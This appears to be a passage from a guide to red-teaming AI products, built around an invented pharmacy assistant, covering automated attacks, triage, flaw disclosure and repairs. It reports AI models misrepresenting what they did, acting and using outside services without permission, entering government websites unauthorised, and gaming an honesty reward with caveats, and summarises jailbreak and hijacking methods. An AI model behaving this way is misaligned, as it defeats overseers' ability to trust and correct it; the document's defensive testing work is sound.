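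The attackers did better in a separate test that hid instructions in material the model reads, where a judge scored them only on the specific question. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained one. So a narrow judge may guide training better than a general one, at least when it is the only reward. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

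### From toolkits to agents that run the operation

Microsoft built PyRIT, a toolkit for its human testers. It began as a collection of one-off scripts (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). The toolkit stores prompts, rewrites or translates them, sends them to the target, scores the replies and records every exchange. Testers can use the parts separately or combine them into an automated conversation in which one model attacks another. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, PyRIT moved Microsoft's red team from fully manual work to testing supported by automation.

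When Microsoft prepared its small Phi-3 models for release, the team spent six weeks writing test sets and running them against successive versions. The tests covered 15 categories of harm and two imagined attackers, one with little skill and one with more. PyRIT rewrote and sent over a thousand prompts and scored the replies, using different instructions for each category. It also ran the less skilled attacker's longer conversations, while people carried out the more skilled attacker's by hand.

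By 2026 an agent could do much of the remaining set-up. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system from the security company Dreadnode in which the tester types an objective in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of rewriting a prompt, writes the program, runs it and ranks the findings by severity. The paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, refers to the time testers would otherwise spend assembling these pieces.

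In the main case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout model on 68 goals. It ran 674 attacks, containing 7,727 tries, in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. The paper gives an attack success rate of 85%, but it also classifies 401 of the attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, and those findings seem to include 152 low-severity cases in which the model refused.

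Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged them, so an error in how it classifies harm could affect both steps. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes, and their system lets a person overrule the judge. They didn't test whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would, and they expect a full operation to take days. The case study is good evidence that the set-up no longer takes long, but weaker evidence about how vulnerable Llama Scout is.

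### Comparing people with programs

The largest direct comparison here also comes from Dreadnode, which runs a website of practice challenges, such as getting a protected chatbot to reveal a secret. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 of these challenges by 1,674 users, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

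Those are shares of people who eventually solved a challenge, however many tries they needed. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. An automated session averaged about 472 attempts and a manual one eight, so the comparison is roughly between succeeding at least once in 472 attempts and at least once in eight. It is still useful, because the ability to make hundreds of attempts is the main reason to automate, but it doesn't show whether a program's individual attempts are any better than a person's.

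Users also chose their own methods, and someone who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined than someone who drops in for ten minutes. On the other hand, people rarely automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, which adds easy successes to the manual total. Mulla and colleagues discuss this effect of difficulty but can't remove it. Automation did better on most individual challenges, though, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also had to infer from users' behaviour who had automated.

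They recommend combining the two methods, with people thinking of promising attacks and programs trying the variations. Their figures don't clearly support this, because users who mixed the methods succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only used automation. People may have mixed methods because they were stuck, in which case the figures are weak evidence about which approach is best. I find the recommendation plausible, but mainly because people and programs tend to find different things.

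Two sessions show how automated and manual attacks differ. In one, a program trying to extract data from a protected table failed 613 times, then succeeded with a small variation that a person would probably never have reached. In the other, a person got a chatbot to reveal its secret on the twelfth try by presenting the request as part of a game. People who succeeded by hand were usually quicker, though it's unclear by how much. The paper gives a ratio of 5.2, but its median times, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, imply a ratio of nearly eight.

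Perez and colleagues had noticed a similar division in 2022, when they compared their program's questions with 2,598 written by paid human adversaries. One trained version of the program wrote questions as difficult and varied as theirs. But 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the program's and as few as 2.3% for the untrained version. The program was more likely than people to find innocent questions that got offensive answers. These questions matter most for goal B, because the pharmacy is mainly worried about customers who mean no harm.

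People seem to be better than automated tools at finding failures that don't fit the existing definition of harm. The DEF CON participant who asked for legal advice had to read the documentation and realise what it implied. An automated judge trained to detect violence or insults would have counted all those replies as harmless. OpenAI adds that people will need more expertise to judge replies as models become more capable, which limits how much an ordinary crowd can contribute on technical subjects.

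Agents may take over more of the inventive work too. Dheekonda and colleagues cite AIRTBench, a 2025 Dreadnode benchmark of 70 challenges, of which the best models of the time solved up to 61% on their own. Models have improved a great deal since then, but solving a challenge that someone else has defined is still easier than noticing that a promise in the documentation is dangerous.

### What goes wrong at scale

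Rewarding volume encourages near-duplicates. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote a single template for insulting questions and changed two words at a time to earn more per hour. At DEF CON in 2024, the developer's panel introduced $50 payments for single examples, partly to keep people motivated. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, and the panel stopped paying for them this way at the end of the first day. Reinforcement learning also led to near-duplicates in Perez's program, where no payment was involved.

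Counting distinct texts doesn't solve this, because two attacks can share no words and still exploit the same weakness. Automated measures of variety can mislead too. Beutel and colleagues found that one method's attacks scored fairly well for variety but looked much the same to a human reader. The pharmacy could group its failures by the rule broken and the apparent cause, and report the number of groups next to the number of failures, since forty wrong answers about missed doses of the same tablet may need only one repair.

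Optimising against a faulty judge is harder to notice. An attacker rewarded for each flag will drift towards questions whose harmless replies the judge wrongly flags, so the share of false alarms may rise well above the rate the pharmacists measured on ordinary customer questions. They need to label a fresh sample of what the attacker produces, and repeat this if the attacker keeps learning.

Coverage can stay narrow even as the number of attempts grows. People in a crowd test what interests them, and most of the reports at DEF CON in 2024 concerned ways around the safety filter, although the documentation made many other claims that participants could have tested. An automated program's questions depend on what its model tends to write. Perez and colleagues warn that such a model may seldom mention some groups of people, so even a very large test can contain few questions about them. The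 pharmacy can fill in its coverage grid by assigning a combination to each tester or automated run, such as Polish-speaking parents asking about liquid medicines.

The last problem is having more reports than anyone can fix. McGregor and colleagues compared checking each of the 200 DEF CON reports to a small peer review, and some reports needed a lawyer or another specialist. Automation makes the imbalance worse. If an engineer needed an hour to reproduce and explain each of the 573 findings that Dreadnode's agent produced in three hours, the work would take more than fourteen weeks, and the serious findings would wait among the rest.

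### When to scale up

The pharmacy should increase the number of attempts only after hand testing has shown what a failure looks like, people have checked the judge, and the repair team has time to deal with the results. If any of these is missing, a bigger test mostly adds work.

For goal A (revealing another customer's record), the first two conditions are easy to meet. The testers have already seen the order lookup return a stranger's record, and a short program can detect this reliably. But the engineers haven't repaired the lookup, so ten thousand more attempts would mostly find the same fault. The pharmacy should wait for the repair and then use automation to search for other routes to the data.

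Goal B takes longer to prepare, because the pharmacists need a rubric and a checked judge. After that, the pace depends on how much time they have to read replies. If the program sends 1,200 questions a week and the judge flags 12% of the replies, the pharmacists have 144 flagged replies to read. They also read one in ten of the unflagged replies as a check, which brings the total to about 250, or twelve and a half hours at three minutes each. If they can spare only half that time, the program should send half as many questions.

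The pharmacy should also track how many new kinds of failure each batch reveals. If the first 1,000 questions reveal eight kinds and the next 1,000 reveal none, running the same program for another week is unlikely to help. Bringing in different testers or using a different model to write the questions would probably reveal more.

A team can add a few people to look for unfamiliar failures without waiting for any of this. A carer or a Polish-speaking pharmacist may be the first to discover what a failure looks like, and a handful of conversations won't overwhelm the engineers.

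A manager who doesn't want bad news could abuse the condition about capacity by keeping the repair team small and then arguing that further testing would be pointless. If the engineers are too busy to deal with more findings, the pharmacy should postpone the launch along with the larger test.

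## Sorting findings and sending each to an owner

The tests of goal A (revealing another customer's record) produced 20 transcripts in which the pharmacy's assistant leaked a planted value. All 20 leaks have the same cause, which is outside the model, but they came from 12 different approaches, so a tester could easily file them as 20 problems, or as 12. To find the shared cause, the team has to triage the failures by reproducing each one, merging duplicates, rating the harm and locating the cause. It then gives the finding to a named person with a deadline and decides who else needs to know.

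### Reproducing and merging

An engineer should be able to reproduce the failure from the written description alone. One rerun is often enough to confirm or rule out a bug in ordinary software, but it may not be enough with a language model, so "could not reproduce" is a poor reason to close a serious finding. The pharmacy's best approach worked nine times in 25. If its true rate is 36%, five reruns would all fail about 11% of the time. The other eleven approaches worked once each, and at a rate of 4% an engineer would need 74 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the leak again.

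It often helps to rerun only part of the system. The tool-call log shows that before each of the 20 leaks, the order lookup had returned another customer's record. An engineer can call the lookup directly, without the model, while logged in as one invented customer and requesting another's order. If the lookup returns the record every time, the only randomness was in whether the assistant requested the record and repeated its contents.

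Some failures never recur. If the assistant recommended a dangerous dose once and then behaved well in 200 reruns, the transcript still proves the failure happened. The team should mark the finding "seen once" and keep it open.

Two failures are duplicates if one repair would stop both. But an assistant may give two customers the same wrong dose for different reasons, once because it read an out-of-date leaflet and once because the model did the arithmetic itself. Until someone finds the cause, merging findings is partly guesswork, so the merged finding should link to every attempt in case the team has to split it again.

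### Rating the harm

Software companies commonly rate security holes with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions. The table applies them to the leaked record and to a case where the assistant told a parent the wrong dose.

| Question | Leaked record | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | The internet | The internet, though nobody attacked |
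| How difficult is it? | Low | Low |
| What account does the attacker need? | An ordinary customer's | An ordinary customer's |
| Must another person do something? | No | The parent must follow the advice |
| Does the damage spread to other systems? | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | None |
| Loss of integrity (altered data) | None | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Score | 6.5, "medium" | 0, "none" |

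The pharmacy's plan rates both failures as critical. An organisation can bring the leak's CVSS score closer to that rating by specifying that confidentiality is especially important to it, which raises the score to 8.3, or "high". The zero for the wrong advice is harder to correct. A generous scorer might count the advice as a loss of integrity, but nobody tampered with any data. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, lets scorers record a danger to people's safety, but it still describes vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

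CVSS 3.1 is also a poor fit for attacks that sometimes fail. It has only two levels of attack complexity, low and high, and two sensible people could disagree about which applies to an attack that works 2% of the time. Choosing high would lower the leak's score from 6.5 to 5.3.

Several proposals aim to do better. A project at OWASP, a software security nonprofit, keeps the CVSS score and adds ratings for features of an AI agent, such as how independently it acts. Microsoft's advice to set priority by impact also works for failures with no attacker. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts about reporting AI flaws. Academics wanted severity ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. For example, a wrong dose can kill one person, while an assistant that always steers people towards the more expensive medicine costs each customer a little but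 adds up to a large total loss. Security specialists wanted reports to stay compatible with the catalogues they already use for software.

The pharmacy can satisfy both groups by rating every finding on its own four-level scale and adding a CVSS score when the fault is in software. The four-level rating should determine the priority.

### Locating the cause

A team can usually find the cause by removing or bypassing one component at a time.

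| Possible cause | How to check | Who receives the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give the bare model the same conversation, without the pharmacy's instructions or filters | Contract manager, who takes it to the developer |
| Filter | See whether the filter examined the reply, and how it scored it | Product engineer |
| Application | Call the tool directly, without the model | Engineering lead |
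| Permissions | List everything the tool's own account can read or change | Engineering lead |
| Policy | Ask the pharmacists which written rule the reply broke | Chief pharmacist |

Many failures have several causes. In goal A, the model requested a record without good reason, the lookup returned it, and the filter let the reply through. The finding should go to whoever can stop the harm even if the other parts fail again. Here that is the application team, which maintains the lookup.

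A lookup that compares the order with the logged-in account can reject every request for another customer's order. A filter that searches replies for other people's medicines would miss some of them. Training the model to reveal less might make leaks rarer, but its replies would still be partly random, and the chain can't retrain a model it rents.

The permissions check may also show that the lookup's database account can read every customer's record, in which case another bug in the tool could expose them all. That weakness should be a separate finding, with the same owner and a later deadline.

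### The report on goal A

A report titled "Assistant tricked into leaking prescription" would probably go to whoever looks after the model, so the title should name the fault instead. The example is invented, including the figure of 64 lookups below.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Order lookup gives any customer's record to any logged-in customer |
| Severity | Critical, because it reveals health details; CVSS 3.1 score 8.3 with confidentiality set to high importance |
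| Version | Launch candidate 3, instructions version 12, filters version 5 |
| What happened | In 64 of 1,000 attempts, the lookup returned another invented customer's record. In 20 of those, the assistant repeated a planted value. |
| Reproduction | An engineer who took no part in the tests called the lookup directly 20 times with mismatched accounts and orders. It returned the record every time. |
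| Cause | The lookup accepts an order number without checking whose order it is. |
| Who could exploit it | A neighbour or former partner with an ordinary account |
| Repairs that would not be enough | Model training, new instructions or a stricter filter, because the lookup would still release the record |
| Owner | The engineering lead, by name, for the application team |
| Deadlines | Today: switch off the lookup in any live service that shares the fault. By 20 November 2026: have a repair ready to test. |
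| Also told | The head of product, because the plan now requires a delay, and the privacy officer |
| Evidence | 20 transcripts and a list of 64 lookups, in the restricted folder |
| Still unknown | Whether the website or the telephone service uses the same lookup |

The unknown at the bottom is the most urgent entry. Delaying the assistant won't protect real customers if the website's order page already uses the same lookup, because their records would be exposed now. The privacy officer therefore has to search the live logs for accounts that fetched other people's orders. If there are any, data protection law in Britain and the EU generally gives the chain 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator. The testers' leaks don't trigger this deadline, because the customers were invented.

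The model's developer has nothing to repair here and doesn't need the report. But if an outside supplier wrote the lookup and also sells it to other pharmacies, the supplier should hear about the problem the same day.

### Two flaws repaired in a day

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security holes that, in some circumstances, would have let an attacker take remote control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the holes immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

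CAISI at first thought that other protections made the two holes useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined the holes with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Anyone who rated each hole separately might have put both at the bottom of the list. A team should therefore reread its minor findings together before closing them. For example, it may seem trivial that the pharmacy's assistant confirms whether an order number exists, but this is more serious if the lookup accepts any order number.

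Britain's AISI started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May. It looked for universal jailbreaks and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more training for its classifiers. AISI also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and more classifier training would do little to catch material that never reaches a classifier.

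Unusually good access made this work possible. CAISI studied the agent's architecture before launch and attacked the released version. AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off account bans during the tests and built special configurations in response to the results. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff. Testers who can see why a monitor passed a message can often locate the fault themselves, so engineers have less to investigate.

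Real attackers wouldn't have this access, and OpenAI acknowledges that they would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. A severity rating should take that into account. The two holes that OpenAI repaired in a day were also in ordinary software, not in the model's behaviour. OpenAI gives no repair times for AISI's reports and doesn't state how many it fully resolved, but it does report AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Near the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

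### How outsiders report flaws

Most people who find a flaw in an AI product have no weekly meeting with its engineers, but some can report it through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security holes. When OpenAI opened one in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful replies because it did not consider them separate bugs that engineers could fix directly. But in August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and in July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. A universal jailbreak suits a bounty better than a single bad reply because the company can define success in advance.

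Bounties still leave gaps. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's scheme defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports on only three. The scheme also sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

In March 2025, after their campaign for legal protection for testers, Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system of flaw disclosure. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules. Companies would accept reports of every kind of flaw, not only security holes, and a shared centre would send each report to every developer affected. The centre would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because anyone who finds one now has to tell each company separately.

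*FLARE-AI*, published the following year, compares 12 reporting systems and shows that they have little in common. Their forms range from seven fields to 53. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms have a separate field only for the model's name. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Only one gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, although someone who attaches such material as evidence may be committing a crime.

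Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields and further questions that depend on the first answers. A reporter can send the completed form to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or download it and handle the rest alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the form. Its design is based on the survey and the experts' comments, so it is not yet known whether it leads to faster fixes.

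In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a procedure for handling misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

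The procedure should be an improvement, since the oldest of the six incidents OpenAI announced that day had happened the previous October. In another, a model wrote summaries that included instructions to ignore developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. But the deadlines only cover when OpenAI must tell the public about a case. OpenAI doesn't have to fix the problem by then, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

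Governments have begun to require some reporting. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the largest models to test them and report serious incidents. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A red team tries to find flaws before that happens, so its findings may fall outside the reporting duty. Companies did notify each other after the testing accidents of summer 2026, but by then their models had attacked real systems.

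Few figures exist on how many AI flaw reports get an answer or a fix. The *FLARE-AI* survey compares what reporting forms require and where reports can go, but doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards. The pharmacy can at least keep its own count of reports received, answered, fixed, retested and still open after a month. It also needs a public address for flaw reports that a person reads, because a customer who has just seen a stranger's prescription shouldn't have to explain it to the assistant.

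### When organisations don't act on findings

In their interviews with 17 practitioners in China, Ren and colleagues found three organisational habits that weaken red teaming: resistance, "mediocracy" and inertia.

Resistance means refusing the change that a finding requires. It is strongest when the product is nearly finished, because fixing a flaw in the basic design then wastes a lot of completed work. One woman tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put everyone under pressure, and her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Junior testers often had more trouble getting their findings accepted. The boss who hinted that the defenders should win and the leaders who halted the tests of weather software resisted in the same way.

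Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean that an organisation accepts a finding but repairs only enough to stay out of trouble. An engineer at an online shopping company said it wouldn't be the least compliant with AI safety rules but would "aim to be the second least". The engineer's reasons were that regulators were unlikely to single out a company in that position, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. A triage team with this habit would rate a finding's severity by how likely a regulator is to notice it.

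Inertia causes harm earlier, by keeping testers from finding the flaw at all. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already described online, assuming engineers had fixed those flaws. A list of closed findings, with the result of each retest, would show whether the fixes had been made.

In one encouraging case, people testing an AI therapy product showed signs of distress, and the team contacted them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The team considered this its duty because those people were helping with the test.

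The study can show that these habits exist but not how common they are, because Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and personal referrals. Their average age was 26, more than half had done red teaming for less than a year, and five were university researchers. Only one was a product manager, so the study contains little from the people who turned findings down, some of whom may have had good reasons. The reliance on government keyword lists also reflects Chinese regulation. Resistance to late findings is probably less specific to China, because rebuilding a finished product is expensive everywhere. In 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, which suggests that something similar can happen at a large American company.

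The pharmacy can make findings harder to ignore by letting an owner reject one only in writing, with a reason and the name of the manager who accepts the risk. If a deadline passes without a repair or a rejection, the finding should go automatically to the owner's manager, so that the tester doesn't have to complain about a more senior colleague to get an answer.

### Test results that stopped a release

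On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

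Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) also reports this remark in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The two faults are worse together, because a user can't easily correct a model that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, whereas Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would focus on making future models safer. Either way, the test results reached someone with the power to stop the launch, and OpenAI stopped it. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 had led to such a decision. OpenAI had partly prepared for one by introducing, for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation that could block a model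 even from use inside the company.

This is still only one case, and an unusual one. The news reports give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, and they describe internal alignment tests without mentioning a red team. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. According to NPR, technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Without that pressure, the same results might not have stopped a launch.

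Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is strong, because a company that can hold back a model on its own judgement can also release one that way. Outsiders could take over the decision only if they had access to the test results, and probably to the model as well.

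The pharmacy's head of product, who wants the launch and has to answer requests to delay it, has a similar conflict of interest. For goal A, though, the plan already requires a delay, and the engineering lead has until 20 November to produce a repair for the testers to attack.

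## Fixing failures and testing the fix

The fix for goal A takes a few lines of ordinary code. The pharmacy's order lookup now checks that an order belongs to the logged-in customer before returning the record. Failures of goal B, bad dosing advice, are rarely that easy to fix. When the assistant tells a customer to double up after a missed dose, no single line of code is wrong, so the team has to decide whether to change the model, add checks around it or limit what it does.

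### Choosing where to make a fix

The speeds and costs below are rough estimates for a company like the pharmacy chain, which rents its model.

| Where | Speed | Cost | Reach | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, and only the developer can do it | High, because part of the training has to run again | Every product built on the new model, and every downloaded copy | Useful knowledge may go too |
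| Safety training | Weeks, usually by the developer | Moderate to high | Every product that uses the new version | Over-refusal, or bad behaviour that becomes harder to see |
| Input and output filters | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained classifier | Low to moderate at first, then a little for every message | Only messages that pass through the filter | Blocked harmless messages and slower replies |
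| Tool permissions | A day to a few weeks | Usually low | Every request to that tool, whatever the model does | Some legitimate requests stop working |
| Product design | Weeks | Moderate | Everyone who uses the redesigned feature | A less flexible service |
| Withholding a feature | Minutes, if someone has built a switch | Little work, but lost custom | Complete while the feature is off | Customers may turn to a worse source |

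Changing the training data is slow, but it is one of the few fixes that still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it without the filters, and the developer can't recall it. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The launch announcement describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The model's ability to break into software grew with that training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in post-training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

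Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and its predecessor, K3, 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but it was still far better at hacking than K3.

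These are best-of-3 rates, which can hide part of the effect. If all the tasks were equally hard, the one-shot rates would be about 54% and 43%. The tasks surely varied in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide. The cut may also matter little to an attacker, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Moonshot said it only wanted to keep an open model from advancing the frontier of hacking ability. Maier takes that argument seriously but points out that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, because it relies on an internal test.

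Safety training changes how a model responds without removing what it knows. Its effects can extend to cases that the training examples don't cover. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models this training only in English, but *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft didn't know whether this would hold for languages with less training text.

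Some failures can't be fixed by changing the model. The same paper cites researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the pieces of text being sent. Only a more secure way of sending the replies could fix that. The pharmacy's lookup also needs a fix outside the model.

The pharmacy addresses the missed-dose failures by changing the product's design. When a customer asks about a missed dose, the assistant now shows the relevant paragraph of the medicine's leaflet and offers a call with a pharmacist, rather than writing its own answer. This is less convenient for customers with complicated questions, but it gives the assistant fewer chances to get the arithmetic wrong.

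A company can also limit a feature to certain people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The pharmacy could similarly answer questions about unusual doses only for its own pharmacists.

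### Evidence that repeated repair works

In *MART* (2023), Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta automated the cycle of attack and repair. One model wrote attacks, and the researchers trained a second model on safe replies to the successful ones. They also trained the attacking model on its successes to make the next round harder. After four rounds, the second model's rate of unsafe replies to adversarial test prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, while its helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

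That reduction is relative, so a model that had given unsafe replies to 40 of 100 prompts would still give about six. The starting model also had little safety training, and the first rounds of repair on such a model probably fix the easiest problems. The result is good evidence that the cycle can replace a lot of hand-written safety data, but weaker evidence about how much it helps a model that is already hard to attack.

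In 2024, Microsoft put its small Phi-3 models through several rounds of red teaming and safety training, which it calls a "break-fix" cycle. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* does not give success rates from before and after the cycle. It warns that a fix may introduce new risks, and suggests that attackers and defenders may achieve more by working together continually than in a single round. It also cites research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will produce it, so training can only make that prompt harder to find.

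In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them to check Claude's inputs and outputs. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

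Anthropic therefore built a less restrictive version. On 10,000 machine-written attacks, the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The comparison is fairly clean because the underlying model was the same. But people did better than the machine-written attacks. In a public contest in February 2025, 339 participants attacked a filtered version for a week, and four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The contest had more participants than the first test and different rules, so the looser filter may not fully explain the failure. Still, the 4.4% rate on a fixed set of attacks was a poor forecast of what determined people could do.

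*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix for a weakness in an earlier output classifier. That classifier evaluated replies without the questions, so attackers could get harmful material past it in forms that looked innocent out of context. The new one evaluates the whole exchange. Testers attacked the new system for 1,700 hours, and Anthropic reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

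This is the best evidence here that several rounds of attack and repair can make a product safer. It covers a narrow set of topics, mainly dangerous weapons and hacking, to which the developer could devote thousands of hours of testing. A wrong dose for a child is harder for a filter to detect than instructions for a weapon, because the same sentence may be right for one customer and dangerous for another.

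### Over-refusal and running cost

After a repair, a team should report both the attack success rate and how often the system blocks harmless messages, because a filter that blocked every message would bring the attack success rate to zero.

The looser version of Constitutional Classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and its successor refused 0.05%. If the same rates applied to the pharmacy's 30,000 weekly conversations, the first filter would needlessly refuse about 114 a week and the second 15. The real numbers would probably be higher, because people ask pharmacies about overdoses and dangerous combinations for good reasons. The average rate also doesn't show which customers are affected, and a filter that refuses one customer in a thousand overall may refuse a carer who manages opioids nearly every time.

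A developer may accept more over-refusal in a stronger model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking than earlier ones. The filters wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic expected them to keep blocking some harmless work. It gave no rates in its summary, so a security researcher choosing between the models would have to try them.

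The pharmacy measures over-refusal with 100 harmless questions that look suspicious. Its pharmacists write them from memory, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is too much or a nurse asking which two medicines must never go together. The team runs the same questions before and after each repair, since the assistant may already have been refusing some of them before the repair.

Filters also use computing power on every message. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their successor starts with a cheap check and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one, so

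added cost = cheap check + share sent on × expensive check

Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as writing a reply, the second uses 25%, and 5% of exchanges go on to the second. The added compute is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 2.3%, compared with 25% for running the second check on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with a version that applied a full classifier to every exchange. The second check never runs on attacks that the first one misses, so testers should also attack the first one on its own.

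### Repairs that only seem to work

A repair may work only for the wording in the report. Before the redesign, the pharmacy's product engineer tried adding an instruction never to recommend a double dose after a "missed dose". The engineer tested it with the sentences from the original finding, which had led to the repair, and the assistant passed every test. But a customer who wrote "forgot my tablet last night, take 2 now?" still got bad advice in some of the reruns.

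Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the type of input as well as the wording. Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. Retesting only with typed messages would have missed this, however many times the team rephrased them.

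A repair can also move the failure elsewhere. If the pharmacy had put a filter on the chat window and left the lookup alone, a neighbour could have tried the telephone service instead. Training can also shift a problem. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward intended to make it more honest. A score that rose with each caveat would have made the training appear to work. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

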